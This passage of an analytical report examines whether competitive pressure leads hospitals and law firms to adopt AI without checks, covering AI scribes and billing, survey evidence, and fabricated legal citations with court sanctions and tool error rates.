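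If hospitals did rush to buy robots because a rival had, most patients probably suffered little and the main cost was money. The cervical cancer trial shows how a more serious harm can go unnoticed. Surgeons could see straight away that patients bled less, but cancer might return years later, when nobody would think to blame the method.

### The New Orleans health system

LCMC Health, a non-profit group of six hospitals in and around New Orleans, adopted an ambient scribe under explicit pressure from a larger rival, Ochsner Health. Its chief medical information officer, Damon Dietrich, feared losing staff rather than patients, and said, "We're going to lose doctors to our competitor." He described the software as a way to reduce burnout and paperwork (Wicklund, 2026, *For Some Health Systems, AI Is Personal*).

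Although competition made the purchase feel urgent, LCMC tried several products first. In 2024 it began three-month pilots with a few companies, comparing how easy the tools were to use, how accurate they were, and how often clinicians had to add or correct something. It had chosen Nabla by April 2025 and began to go live in September. Employed doctors received the tool first, with residents and clinicians at affiliated universities to follow. Moving from the first pilots to routine use took most of a year, and perhaps longer.

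The pilots were limited because a clinician's corrections don't reveal a symptom that the software left out and the clinician had forgotten, only the mistakes the clinician notices. The monitoring Dietrich described for early 2026 mainly concerned use of the tool. LCMC initially aimed for half its doctors to adopt it, and planned to take licences away from those who didn't use it. Dietrich also said that a health system should ask sellers how they check their models' quality and keep monitoring the technology over several years.

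Wicklund reports that many health systems now compare AI scribes in contests they call bake-offs. The Pittsburgh system UPMC split an estimated 1,800 doctors between two products. A bake-off shows which of two scribes is better, but it can't show whether notes are more accurate than before unless some doctors work without either.

LCMC is one case, described by the executive in charge, and a health system that bought in haste would be less likely to tell a reporter about its purchase. The case does show that fear of a rival needn't stop a hospital from testing. Ambient scribes may be easier to test than most tools, since doctors can compare the note with a visit they have just finished.

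### What surveys of pressure measure

The language around AI adoption is much more urgent than the experimental results warrant. Law360's *As Law Firms Race To Adopt AI, Cost Concerns Grow* describes leaders under pressure to "dive into the AI waters or watch competitors swim away". Surveys seem to show the same pressure, but software sellers ran many of them.

Tech.co, which also promotes deals on business technology, surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives and managers for *58% of Businesses Using AI Motivated by "Pressure from Competitors"* (2025). It says that 58% of businesses using AI started because of pressure from competitors. But it asked where the pressure to implement AI was coming from, which assumes there was some, so a manager who bought a tool because it saved time could still have named competitors.

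In law, software sellers also report that clients are putting strong pressure on firms to adopt AI. In the *Legal AI Adoption Index* from Litera, which sells software to law firms, 85% of firms feel or expect client pressure over their AI strategy. Because that figure combines the two answers, it doesn't show how many firms have heard from a client. *Clients pressure firm and in-house lawyers to adopt legal AI* (Carolino, 2026) reports a similar message from DISCO, which sells software for searching legal documents. These reports are hard to reconcile with Everlaw's survey, in which most corporate legal departments neither encouraged nor required their outside firms to use AI. Clients may expect firms to use AI without asking for it, but a firm that only expects pressure can easily be wrong.

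Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports that competition is the main reason law firms adopt AI. The survey had 760 respondents from law firms and corporate legal departments. Bloomberg Law also sells technology to lawyers, which gives it a reason to promote AI, but it found that AI had brought only modest gains in efficiency. Most respondents to the 8am survey that LawNext reported, however, felt little or no pressure to match competitors, though many of them worked alone. The questions also differ, and a lawyer can believe that competition drives the profession towards AI without feeling much pressure personally.

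Two weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) gave a different main reason for the growth in AI use, which firms attributed to their own lawyers' enthusiasm. All 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that described their technology had used legal AI tools in 2025. At Norton Rose Fulbright, a managing partner also credited clients. Enthusiasm is hard to separate from rivalry, though, as an executive at Eversheds Sutherland said lawyers were asking to join pilots because they didn't want to fall behind.

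In the same article, the chief information officer of Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner said that vetting tools, training staff and setting up rules had slowed the firm's adoption, while its lawyers were eager to go faster. At that firm, at least, pressure had not yet removed the checks. But firms chose which questions to answer, and a firm that had skipped vetting had little reason to say so.

### Exaggerated claims

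Firms often see only what their rivals choose to announce. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, tested whether competition makes American public companies exaggerate their use of AI, a practice known as AI washing. Competition might instead make companies keep quiet about AI to avoid helping their rivals.

Ju measured pressure by comparing a company's research spending over five years with that of its competitors, giving more weight to those with similar products. She then sorted companies into ten groups relative to their peers, first by how much they talked about their AI investments in annual reports or earnings calls, and then by the share of their employees with AI skills. A company's score is its first group number minus its second, so a company in the eighth group for talk and the fifth for skilled staff would score 3, which suggests exaggeration. A negative score suggests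 that a company says less than it could.

Companies under more pressure scored higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in pressure was associated with a rise of 0.78 in the score, or about 15% of its usual variation. Pressure was also linked to more AI investment, but the increase in talk was larger. The result held when Ju tested whether competitors were the cause, using tax credits in other states that encouraged competitors there to spend more on research without directly affecting the company itself.

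The effect is modest. Counting skilled employees works reasonably well for companies that build their own AI, but a law firm or hospital that buys finished software could use it every day without hiring any AI specialists. On this measure, its honest description of that use would look exaggerated.

In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission took action against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for overstating their use of AI. Rivals that believed such claims might have rushed to adopt AI to match capabilities the two firms didn't have.

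Exaggeration makes copying more dangerous than it is in the cascade models, where each firm sees what the others really chose. But it doesn't seem to have led most firms to overestimate their rivals' adoption. Firms in both the European and Italian experiments usually underestimated how many of their competitors had adopted the technology.

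## What firms lose by adopting late

If a tool is worth $1,000 a month to a firm, and the firm buys it ten months after its rivals, it loses $10,000. The loss stops growing once the firm has the tool. The firm loses much more if clients leave for good during those ten months. Sellers usually warn of lasting losses, but researchers have mostly measured temporary ones, and they have better evidence for hospitals than for law firms or banks.

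### Law firms that lag and prosper

The most expensive American law firms seem to have adopted AI less thoroughly than cheaper ones, and so far this has not visibly hurt them. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, report that revenue at the Am Law 100, the 100 American firms with the highest revenue, grew by 13.0% in 2025. Billable hours at 50 of those firms grew by only 0.1%. The Am Law 100 raised their rates by about 9%, which probably explains most of the revenue growth, although revenue also includes fixed fees and foreign offices, which the figure for hours excludes.

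Zhang and colleagues also used a ranking by the careers guide Chambers Associate, which sorts firms into tiers by how well they have integrated AI. They could match 41 firms to financial data. Firms in the top tier averaged $1.30 million in revenue per lawyer, compared with $1.61 million in the lower "Endorsed" tier.

This correlation doesn't mean that AI reduces revenue. The revenue figures are for 2024 and the tiers for 2026, so comparing them reveals little about AI's effect on revenue. The correlation is also modest (a rank correlation of 0.32, p = 0.04), and the tiers reflect the opinions of junior lawyers, not measured use. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that cheaper firms may have more reason to adopt because their clients compare prices, while the clients of expensive firms may be more likely to forbid AI on sensitive matters. Zhang and both coauthors work for micro1,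 a company that publishes tests of legal AI, but the revenue figures come from other sources.

Rising prices can also hide a fall in profit. In the paper's model, cheaper firms improve with AI and take the most price-sensitive work from the expensive firm, which then charges its remaining clients more. Suppose an hour of work costs a firm $300 to provide. Some clients need 50 hours in total and would pay up to $1,000 an hour, and others need 50 hours and would pay up to $700. The firm charges $700, because it earns a profit of 100 × $400 = $40,000 at that price and only 50 × $700 = $35,000 at $1,000. If rivals then take 20 of the price-sensitive hours, charging $700 yields only 80 × $400 = $32,000, so the firm raises its price to $1,000 and earns $35,000. Its price is now 43% higher than before, and its profit is an eighth lower.

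Revenue also falls in this example, but the revenue of the Am Law 100 rose, so large firms as a group are not yet losing in this way. A little work may be shifting away from them. Midsize firms' hours grew by roughly 5% in the second half of 2025, and clients have been moving routine work to firms that charge about $600 an hour instead of more than $1,000. But clients were doing this long before generative AI, and nobody has isolated how much AI has added to the shift.

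Clients could also leave law firms altogether and do the work themselves. The share of American private-sector lawyers employed outside law firms barely changed between 2019 (28.7%) and 2024 (29.0%), so companies had not begun hiring lawyers faster to replace their law firms. Individuals have changed more. Someone represented themselves in 16.8% of federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding prisoners' petitions, after nearly two decades between 9.5% and 12.1%. Many of these litigants may never have been able to afford a lawyer, in which case no firm lost them as clients. Household spending on legal services was still 12.1% above its earlier trend in 2025.

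### Faster lawyers, unmeasured firms

AI speeds up some legal tasks. In a randomised experiment reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025), law students did six legal tasks with or without AI. AI significantly raised productivity on five of them, by roughly 38% to 115% with Vincent AI, a legal research tool, and by 34% to 140% with OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model. The quality of the work also improved, though o1-preview led to some invented sources. At constant quality, a 38% gain in productivity cuts the time for a task by about 28%, and a 140% gain cuts it by 58%.

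A firm without AI doesn't necessarily lose much. A firm that bills by the hour and finishes in half the time earns half as much, unless it finds more work or raises its rates. A firm that charges a fixed fee keeps the saving, so it loses more by adopting late. The experiment's participants were students, and experienced lawyers may gain less on work they already do quickly. The experiment also measured single tasks, and much of a lawyer's week goes to meetings, negotiation and waiting for other people.

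Roughly two-thirds of the 213 law-firm chief operating officers and administrators in a 2026 Blickstein Group survey said their firm did not formally document efficiency gains from AI, according to Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week*. The gains may still be real, but a firm that hasn't measured its own can't know what a rival loses by waiting. Any announcement by such a firm that AI has transformed its practice is weak evidence for other firms.

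Waiting has also brought law firms better tools. Harvey, which sells legal AI, publishes a test that counts a task as passed only if the software meets every requirement. The best score rose from about 7% in May 2026 to 25% in October. Firms that bought in May could usually upgrade, so their remaining advantage over firms that bought in October was whatever their lawyers had learned from five months with weaker tools. They may have learned a good deal about how the tools fail, which is useful for checking.

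### Time saved by ambient scribes

Researchers have studied ambient scribes in enough hospitals to estimate what late adopters lose. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues) followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres that introduced scribes between June 2023 and August 2025. It compared changes in the work of the 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with changes in the work of the rest. Two other studies used similar comparisons.

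| Study | Clinicians with a scribe | Change in time writing notes | Change in visits | Extra billing per clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues, five centres | 1,809 | 16.0 minutes less per 8 hours of scheduled patient time | 0.49 more a week | $167 a month |
| Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, University of California, San Francisco | 698 | Not measured | 0.80 more a week | $3,044 a year (about $254 a month) |
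| Pearlman, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, University of Chicago | 125 | 1.8 minutes less per appointment | No clear change | Not measured |

The San Francisco hospital is also one of the five centres, so the first two rows partly describe the same doctors.

The savings in the first row are per eight hours of patient time, a unit people often drop. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, a press release from one of the five centres, calls the savings "daily", and the American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* gives the minutes without a time period. A doctor who sees patients for 20 hours a week would save 2.5 × 16 = 40 minutes a week, about half of what "16 minutes a day" suggests.

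Clinicians' total time in the records system fell by only 13.4 minutes, so they also spent some of the saved time elsewhere in it, perhaps reading the drafts. They worked less outside scheduled hours, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

None of these studies was randomised. Clinicians mostly chose whether to use a scribe, and those who volunteered may have been the ones who expected to gain most. But the averages also include many people who hardly used the software. Only 32% of adopters in the five-centre study used it for at least half their visits, and those clinicians saved 27.3 minutes and saw about one more patient a week.

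A hospital that adopts a year late loses about $2,000 in billing per clinician, at $167 a month, or $1 million for 500 clinicians. This estimate doesn't subtract the year of software payments the hospital saves. Rotenstein and colleagues consider their monthly figure conservative because they used Medicare's rates and counted only ordinary visits.

A hospital might lose staff as well as income, as LCMC feared in New Orleans. AI scribes seem to make clinicians' work more bearable. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* cites a study of 263 clinicians at six health systems in which burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. But a fall in reported burnout after a month does not show that doctors leave hospitals that lack scribes.

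### Billing gains and the insurers' reply

Some hospitals report much larger gains. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) describes a Peterson Health Technology Institute report in which one health system gained $1,004 a month per clinician, six times the five-centre estimate. Axios' *Future of Health Care* mentions a case study of another AI scribe with gains of up to $1,000. These success stories are a poor guide to the average gain, but the sums are large enough to interest a hospital's finance director.

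Much of the extra money comes from coding, the step that turns a medical record into a bill. American doctors bill most office visits at one of five levels, and more complex visits pay more. A scribe that records every problem a patient mentions can justify a higher level. The higher level may reflect work that doctors used to leave out of their notes, or the practice may be charging for complexity that made no difference to the patient's care, which insurers call upcoding.

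Trilliant Health examined six health systems that had adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of established patients' visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. But the study had no comparison group, most of those years came before scribes were common, and the billing rules changed in 2021. Trilliant Health thinks fuller notes are a more likely explanation than fraud.

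Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* looked at diagnoses of anaemia from severe blood loss after childbirth. At the hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest, its rate rose from 3% to 15% between 2022 and early 2025, while the rate of blood transfusions rose only from 0.7% to 0.9%. The association, which represents insurers, attributes the pattern to AI coding, but it chose these hospitals because the diagnosis had grown so fast there, and a change in coding policy could have had the same effect.

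A later study by insurers puts the added cost of AI-assisted coding at $942 million through 2025, according to *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026). Companies that sell billing tools blame the billing system rather than AI, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026). Both groups have a financial interest in whether hospitals appear to overcharge.

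Insurers can reduce the extra income that AI scribes bring in. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) report in *Policy brief* that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically reducing many top-level claims by one level unless the records clearly supported the higher one. They expect such responses to erode the gains from scribes, so late adopters would miss the temporary income and then face lower payments "set after everyone else's gains have been priced in".

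Suppose insurers pay each hospital 100, and an AI scribe lets a hospital bill 5% more for the same patients. If insurers then cut rates for every hospital until total spending returns to its original level, the gains from adopting can cancel out, but a hospital without a scribe still loses revenue because it gets the lower rates without the extra billing.

| Share of hospitals with a scribe | Income with a scribe | Income without one |
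|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 |
| 10% | 104.5 | 99.5 |
| 50% | 102.4 | 97.6 |
| 90% | 100.5 | 95.7 |
| All | 100 | – |

Early adopters gain at first, but once every hospital has a scribe, each receives 100 again and also has to pay for the software. A hospital that holds out receives about 5 less than its neighbours at every stage, and its income falls as more of them adopt, even though it has changed nothing. It can close the gap by buying a scribe, but it can't recover the income it lost while it waited. If patients received the same care throughout, the hospitals together have paid for software only to keep the income they started with.

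Insurers have not yet cut payments this thoroughly. Medicare, the government programme for older Americans, cut its payments for most services by 2.5% in 2026 on the assumption that technology had made doctors more productive. As in the example, the cut applies to doctors whether or not they bought any technology. But office visits, where scribes are mainly used, are exempt, according to the California Medical Association's *CMS finalizes significant changes in 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule*. Holmgren and colleagues found no rise in refused claims among doctors with scribes, but their data end in April 2025, before Cigna's rule began.

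Insurers can also reduce individual claims instead of cutting everyone's rates. This takes money back from the hospitals that gained it, which lowers the cost of adopting late. The American Hospital Association complains in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that some insurers reduce claims automatically, without reading the medical records. If so, a hospital can lose payment for care it correctly billed as complex, whether or not it uses AI. If insurers do read the records, hospitals with sparse notes are most at risk, and late adopters may need an AI scribe to defend their ordinary bills.

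Dai and colleagues expect late adopters to be mostly small practices and clinics for poorer patients, because these lack the money and staff to set up the software. An extra diagnosis doesn't always earn a hospital money. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers more for sicker members, and the hospital benefits only if its contract gives it a share of the increase.

The billing race also changes the incentive to check. In the earlier game between two firms, errors hurt the firm. In billing, a wrongly added diagnosis brings a hospital money until an auditor finds it, so reviewing the draft note carefully can reduce the hospital's income. Dai and colleagues propose that hospitals make doctors actively review each diagnosis, and that auditors compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings. A hospital that bought its scribe mainly for the revenue has little reason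 to adopt these checks voluntarily.

### Adopting before a field is ready

Early adopters may also gain little. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, studied Chinese listed companies from 2016 to 2022. They measured each technical field's readiness for AI by how often its patents also involved AI, and each company's AI capability from its disclosures, hiring and assets. Companies with more AI capability gained more in productivity and innovation in fields that were ready for AI, but the gains were limited in fields that were unprepared or obsolete.

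The gains grew mainly because the fields advanced, not because companies moved into better ones. A single company can do little to speed up its field. Zeng and colleagues give the example of drug discovery, where early attempts to use AI disappointed because researchers lacked access to much of the biological data and the simulations were crude. Companies that waited for better data avoided those failures.

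These findings compare fields that were ready with fields that weren't, so they don't show whether a company that started too early was better or worse off once its field caught up. Its staff may have learned something useful, or it may have been stuck with systems built for old methods. Most of the data also predate generative AI, which a law firm can use without building anything.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds a J-shaped relationship between AI adoption and profit margins at large American companies from 2016 to 2025. Margins dip in the early stages of adoption and are higher among companies that use AI heavily. If adoption causes this pattern, a late adopter's margins would dip after its rivals' margins had recovered. But profitable companies may be able to afford more AI, and the researchers claim only a correlation. They found no link between adoption and revenue per employee,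 which one would expect to rise if AI made staff more productive.

The sample includes banks and insurers, but technology companies account for two-thirds of the deepest adopters, so the J-curve is weak evidence about finance. A late bank might have to match price cuts like those in Menkhoff's German experiment, or lose customers to chatbots, as the British government fears. Neither source measures what a late bank has lost. By contrast, in trading that depends on speed, a slower firm can lose to faster rivals every day.

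### Whether the loss grows

Firms that adopt late would lose more over time if early adopters kept learning things that late ones couldn't buy. The scribe studies don't show whether this happens. Extra billing in San Francisco rose during the year after adoption, but few doctors had used a scribe for that long, and the five-centre estimates are most reliable for the first five months. Most adopters use scribes lightly, which suggests that habits matter more than the purchase date. A late hospital has to build those habits too, but it can copy training that worked elsewhere, and the basic software is getting cheaper. Doximity, an online network for doctors, already gives its members a free scribe.

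It has so far only been asserted, not shown, that law firms suffer a lasting loss by adopting late. For banks outside high-speed trading, such a loss is plausible, but no one has measured it. Hospitals do lose some billing by waiting, but not much in a few months. At the five-centre average gain of $167 a month per clinician, a three-month test before launch would cost about $500 in forgone billing. At the best reported gain, $1,004 a month, it would cost about $3,000. Unless insurers or rivals do something drastic in those three months, a hospital gains little by skipping the test.

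## Fabricated citations and the state of checking in law

Lawyers keep filing fabricated citations, even though they can find out in a minute or two whether a case exists. Hospitals, by comparison, need months to test an AI scribe. If competition makes firms drop checks, it should have trouble making them drop one this quick. Because court filings are public and opponents gain by catching fabrications, courts now have a better record of skipped checks than hospitals or banks do.

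### How an invented case reaches a judge

A language model writes text that resembles the text it learned from, and legal citations follow a common pattern of two party names, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports, a page and a year. A model can fill in that pattern when no such case exists. It can also attach an invented quotation to a real case, or get a real case wrong. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the errors that American courts have discussed into five kinds, which need different checks.

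| Error | Check that catches it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Look up the citation in a legal database |
| The name belongs to one case and the citation to another | Look it up and compare the names |
| The page number is wrong | Open the opinion at that page |
| The quotation isn't in the opinion | Search the opinion for the quoted words |
| The case doesn't support the point | Read the opinion |

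The last error, citing a real case for the wrong point, is the hardest to catch. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that such a citation will pass a database search, and a quick skim may confirm that the case is in roughly the right area of law.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in 2025, a lawyer wrote his own drafts, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, and used other AI tools to check the result for errors. He then filed the briefs without reading them. In the opening brief, 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. Most of the cases were real, so looking up their names would have missed most of the fabricated quotations, according to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a summary of court orders from a company that sells legal data.

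Errors also get through when several people handle a document and each leaves the checking to someone else. Legal Futures' *Why law firms are getting AI supervision wrong* (2026) describes a small English dispute about the return of goods. A paralegal used AI for the legal research. A consultant solicitor signed a statement that the documents were true but hadn't checked them. A director of the firm then filed a legal argument with her name at the end, and later claimed not to have reviewed it. The argument cited real cases, but the citations were wrong and the cases didn't support it. The other side's lawyer noticed, and in April 2026 the judge referred two solicitors to their regulator.

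### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting court decisions about such errors in April 2025. By late November 2026, his AI Hallucination Cases database held 2,334 decisions from dozens of countries, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

*Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) counts 11 American entries for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025, and 668 for 2026 up to 27 July. The count rose fourteenfold from 2024 to 2025, while the share of legal professionals using generative AI in the 8am surveys little more than doubled, so growth in the number of users can't explain all of the increase. People probably used AI for more of their work, judges wrote about the problem more often, and Charlotin started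 looking for cases.

Most of the people responsible are not lawyers. By Vaquill's count in October 2026, about 885 of the 1,492 American decisions involved people representing themselves and about 587 involved lawyers. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list that also includes suspected errors. Of its first 100 entries, 64% involved people representing themselves and 18% involved lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The argument that competition weakens checking doesn't apply to people representing themselves.

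The database has no denominator, so it can't show how common fabricated citations are. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million filed since January 2023, a rate of one in 42,000. Clio sells software to law firms, and the comparison makes the problem look very small. Many of those 40 million cases probably ended without anyone filing a written legal argument. The share of AI-assisted briefs that contain a fabricated citation would be more useful, but nobody knows how many briefs are AI-assisted.

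No one knows how many errors go unnoticed, either. Charlotin generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and discussed it in more than a passing reference. His database therefore misses cases where a judge quietly ignores a fake case or a lawyer withdraws a brief after a phone call from the other side. Patrick Herald, who wrote the Legal Futures article and works for a legal software company, says both Charlotin's and Lee's totals are almost certainly "vast undercounts". Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered, even though he has built a citation checker and would have more to gain from saying the opposite.

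### Small firms make most of the errors

In the 8am survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals, conducted in September and October 2025, 69% said they used generative AI for work, up from 31% a year earlier. Training and policies had not kept pace, LawNext reports. Of those surveyed, 54% said their firm had given no training in responsible use and had no plans to. In addition, 43% said their firm had no AI policy and no plans for one, and only 9% said it had a written policy that it actively enforced.

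These figures sound worse than they are, because 83% of the respondents worked alone or in firms of two to five lawyers. A lawyer who works alone has little need for a written policy. If she reads every case she cites, she checks better than a large firm whose policy nobody follows. The lack of training matters more, because she also has no colleague to warn her.

Respondents at firms of 21 or more lawyers felt more pressure from competitors than other respondents did: 17% of them felt no pressure, compared with 39% of all respondents. Only about 65 respondents worked at firms that size, so the true figure for them could easily be 10% or 25%, but the gap is probably too wide to be chance.

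Most of the errors come from small firms. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the size of each firm at fault in 114 American cases from Charlotin's database that involved lawyers.

| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101–1,000 lawyers | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 1.6% |
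| Government offices | 2 | 1.6% |

Small firms account for 90% of the total, but most law firms are small. Pfefferkorn did not compare her figures with the number of firms or lawyers of each size, so we can't tell from her study whether a small firm is more likely than a large one to file a fabricated citation.

Even so, if fear of rivals made firms skip checks, errors should be most common where that fear is greatest, and they don't seem to be. Large firms feel more pressure but also report more preparation. In a survey for Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Ramps Up AI Training to Combat Breach Threats, Misuses* (2026), about 70% of the firms that described their training offered lessons in generative AI, and 57% of participating firms had a team to govern its use. These figures are self-reported, and some of what the firms call training is encouragement to use the tools.

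The comparison is imperfect. Large firms do much of their work outside court, and if a memo about a merger misdescribes a case, the mistake stays in the client's file. Competition may also affect small firms in ways unrelated to AI. A lawyer who takes on too many low-fee cases to stay in business could have no time to check, even if she doesn't care what software her rivals use. But rivalry over AI itself explains little of what is in the database, and overwork, thin staffing and ignorance of how the tools fail explain more.

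### Fletcher v. Experian and Pinsent Masons

In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a lawyer filed a reply brief in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The court ordered her to explain, and her first response did not mention AI. The judges concluded that she had used AI to draft a substantial part, if not all, of the brief and had not checked the result. They could not say which tool had produced the errors.

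On 18 February 2026 the court fined her $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility. Searching the cited opinions for the quoted words would have revealed the problem before filing. It apparently didn't hurt her side of the appeal, since six weeks earlier the court had thrown out a fee penalty against the trial lawyer, which is presumably what her side had asked for.

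Pinsent Masons is a large international law firm with the databases, junior staff and money to check its citations. In *Cork v Smith*, a case in the Insolvency and Companies Court in England, it gave the judge references to cases that did not exist. The firm then used AI again to draft a letter explaining the error, and the letter was also inaccurate. LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026) reports that Judge Mullen found the firm had misled the court both times, and that the letter had "muddied the waters". The firm and three of its solicitors now face the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

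A firm that hadn't yet understood the risk could have made the first mistake, but when it made the second, it knew exactly what could go wrong and a judge was waiting for its answer. The New York lawyer whose client lost by default did the same thing when he had to explain himself, so the problem isn't limited to one firm. People used to drafting with AI seem to keep using it out of habit, even after an embarrassing error.

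Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms in New York, apologised to a federal bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for a filing with invented citations, according to AEI, a think tank in Washington. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had a policy and had trained more than 200 employees, so surveys that count policies and training sessions would put it among the best prepared. After learning that the quotations in his filing did not exist, the lawyer submitted a correction that deleted the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court fined him $2,500 and did not penalise the firm.

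### What lawyers say went wrong

Lawyers often give lack of time as their reason for not checking AI citations, and Liu and colleagues cite three such cases. Pfefferkorn, drawing partly on reporting by the news site 404 Media, adds heavy caseloads, unreliable colleagues and assistants, illness, and relatives who need care. In a Delaware case, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility. The judge fined only the other two lawyers.

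Some firms have organised their work so that nobody has time to check citations. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months. At their firm, unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments and the lawyers did not check the citations. The lawyers first called the errors typographical, and one told the court three times that AI had not been involved before saying that it might have been. Of the American cases, this one comes closest to showing how cheap, high-volume work displaces checking, although Vaquill's summary does not cover the firm's prices or its rivals.

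People facing a penalty have an incentive to say they were overwhelmed, and judges don't always believe them. According to *Flatter Me*, from the newsletter misaligned bits, an American government lawyer said he had accidentally overwritten his draft, "felt panicked" and had AI rewrite it. The court did not find his account credible and publicly reprimanded him. In *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, Belanger (2025) reviewed 23 sanctioned cases and found that judges often said admitting to AI use was the simplest way to get a lighter penalty.

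The government lawyer's case also matters because he had no clients to lose to a rival. Neither did the senior English prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in 2026. The Guardian, quoted in the Cedar Lounge Revolution's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understands that the reference came from an AI answer in an ordinary internet search, which would not have required anyone to buy or approve a tool. If public lawyers make the same mistake, deadlines and convenience can produce it without competition. But there are too few such cases to tell whether public lawyers make it less often.

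### How often the tools are wrong

The most quoted error rate for legal research software is out of date. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere tested products that use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a database of real law and write an answer from what they find. The products gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a study of how AI handles missing legal sources, cites earlier work in which general chatbots gave such answers at least 58% of the time. The Stanford comparison included GPT-4, which has long been superseded. Sellers had marketed some of the legal products as free of hallucinations, meaning material the AI invents. Charlotin has since compared their old and new advertising, and beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims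 from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that he found most had overclaimed and then backed away, at least implicitly.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a newer Stanford study, tested tools from the two main legal publishers on surveys of state law, in which a lawyer asks which of the fifty states have a particular rule. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance.

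| Tool | Correct answers | Share of real rules it found |
|---|---|---|
| Answering yes every time | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% |
| STARA, a research tool from Stanford | 83% | 87% |

Westlaw's tool too often claimed that a state had a rule when it didn't, and Lexis's tool missed most of the rules that existed. Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it. The answer key, which government lawyers had compiled over six months, also had gaps. After corrections, STARA's score rose to 92%, but the researchers, who had helped to build STARA, did not correct the commercial tools' scores, which may be somewhat too low. These percentages measure wrong answers of every kind on one difficult task, so they don't show that legal software has become worse since the 17% to 33% result.

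The best recent figures on outright fabrication come from Liu and colleagues, who gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT, each once the free default, and checked more than 8,000 citations. The GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% in the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These rates are minimums because they count only nonexistent cases and mismatched names.

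If each citation independently has a 1.23% chance of being fabricated, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one fake. At 6.57%, the chance is 74%. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify. OpenAI's models since GPT-5.1 may do better, and so may paid versions that look cases up, but a litigant who can't afford a lawyer probably uses a free tool.

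Software can also do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in real appeal briefs from before 2022 and had five models look for them. The best, GPT-5 with access to legal databases, caught 84% of the errors. It was reliable on invented cases and mismatched names, weaker on cases that didn't support the point they were cited for (83%), and poor on wrong page numbers (53%), partly because free databases often leave out the official ones. Judging by its scores, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, and somebody has to look into each one. It also found a few mistakes the original lawyers had made without AI.

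### Whether penalties and rules have slowed the errors

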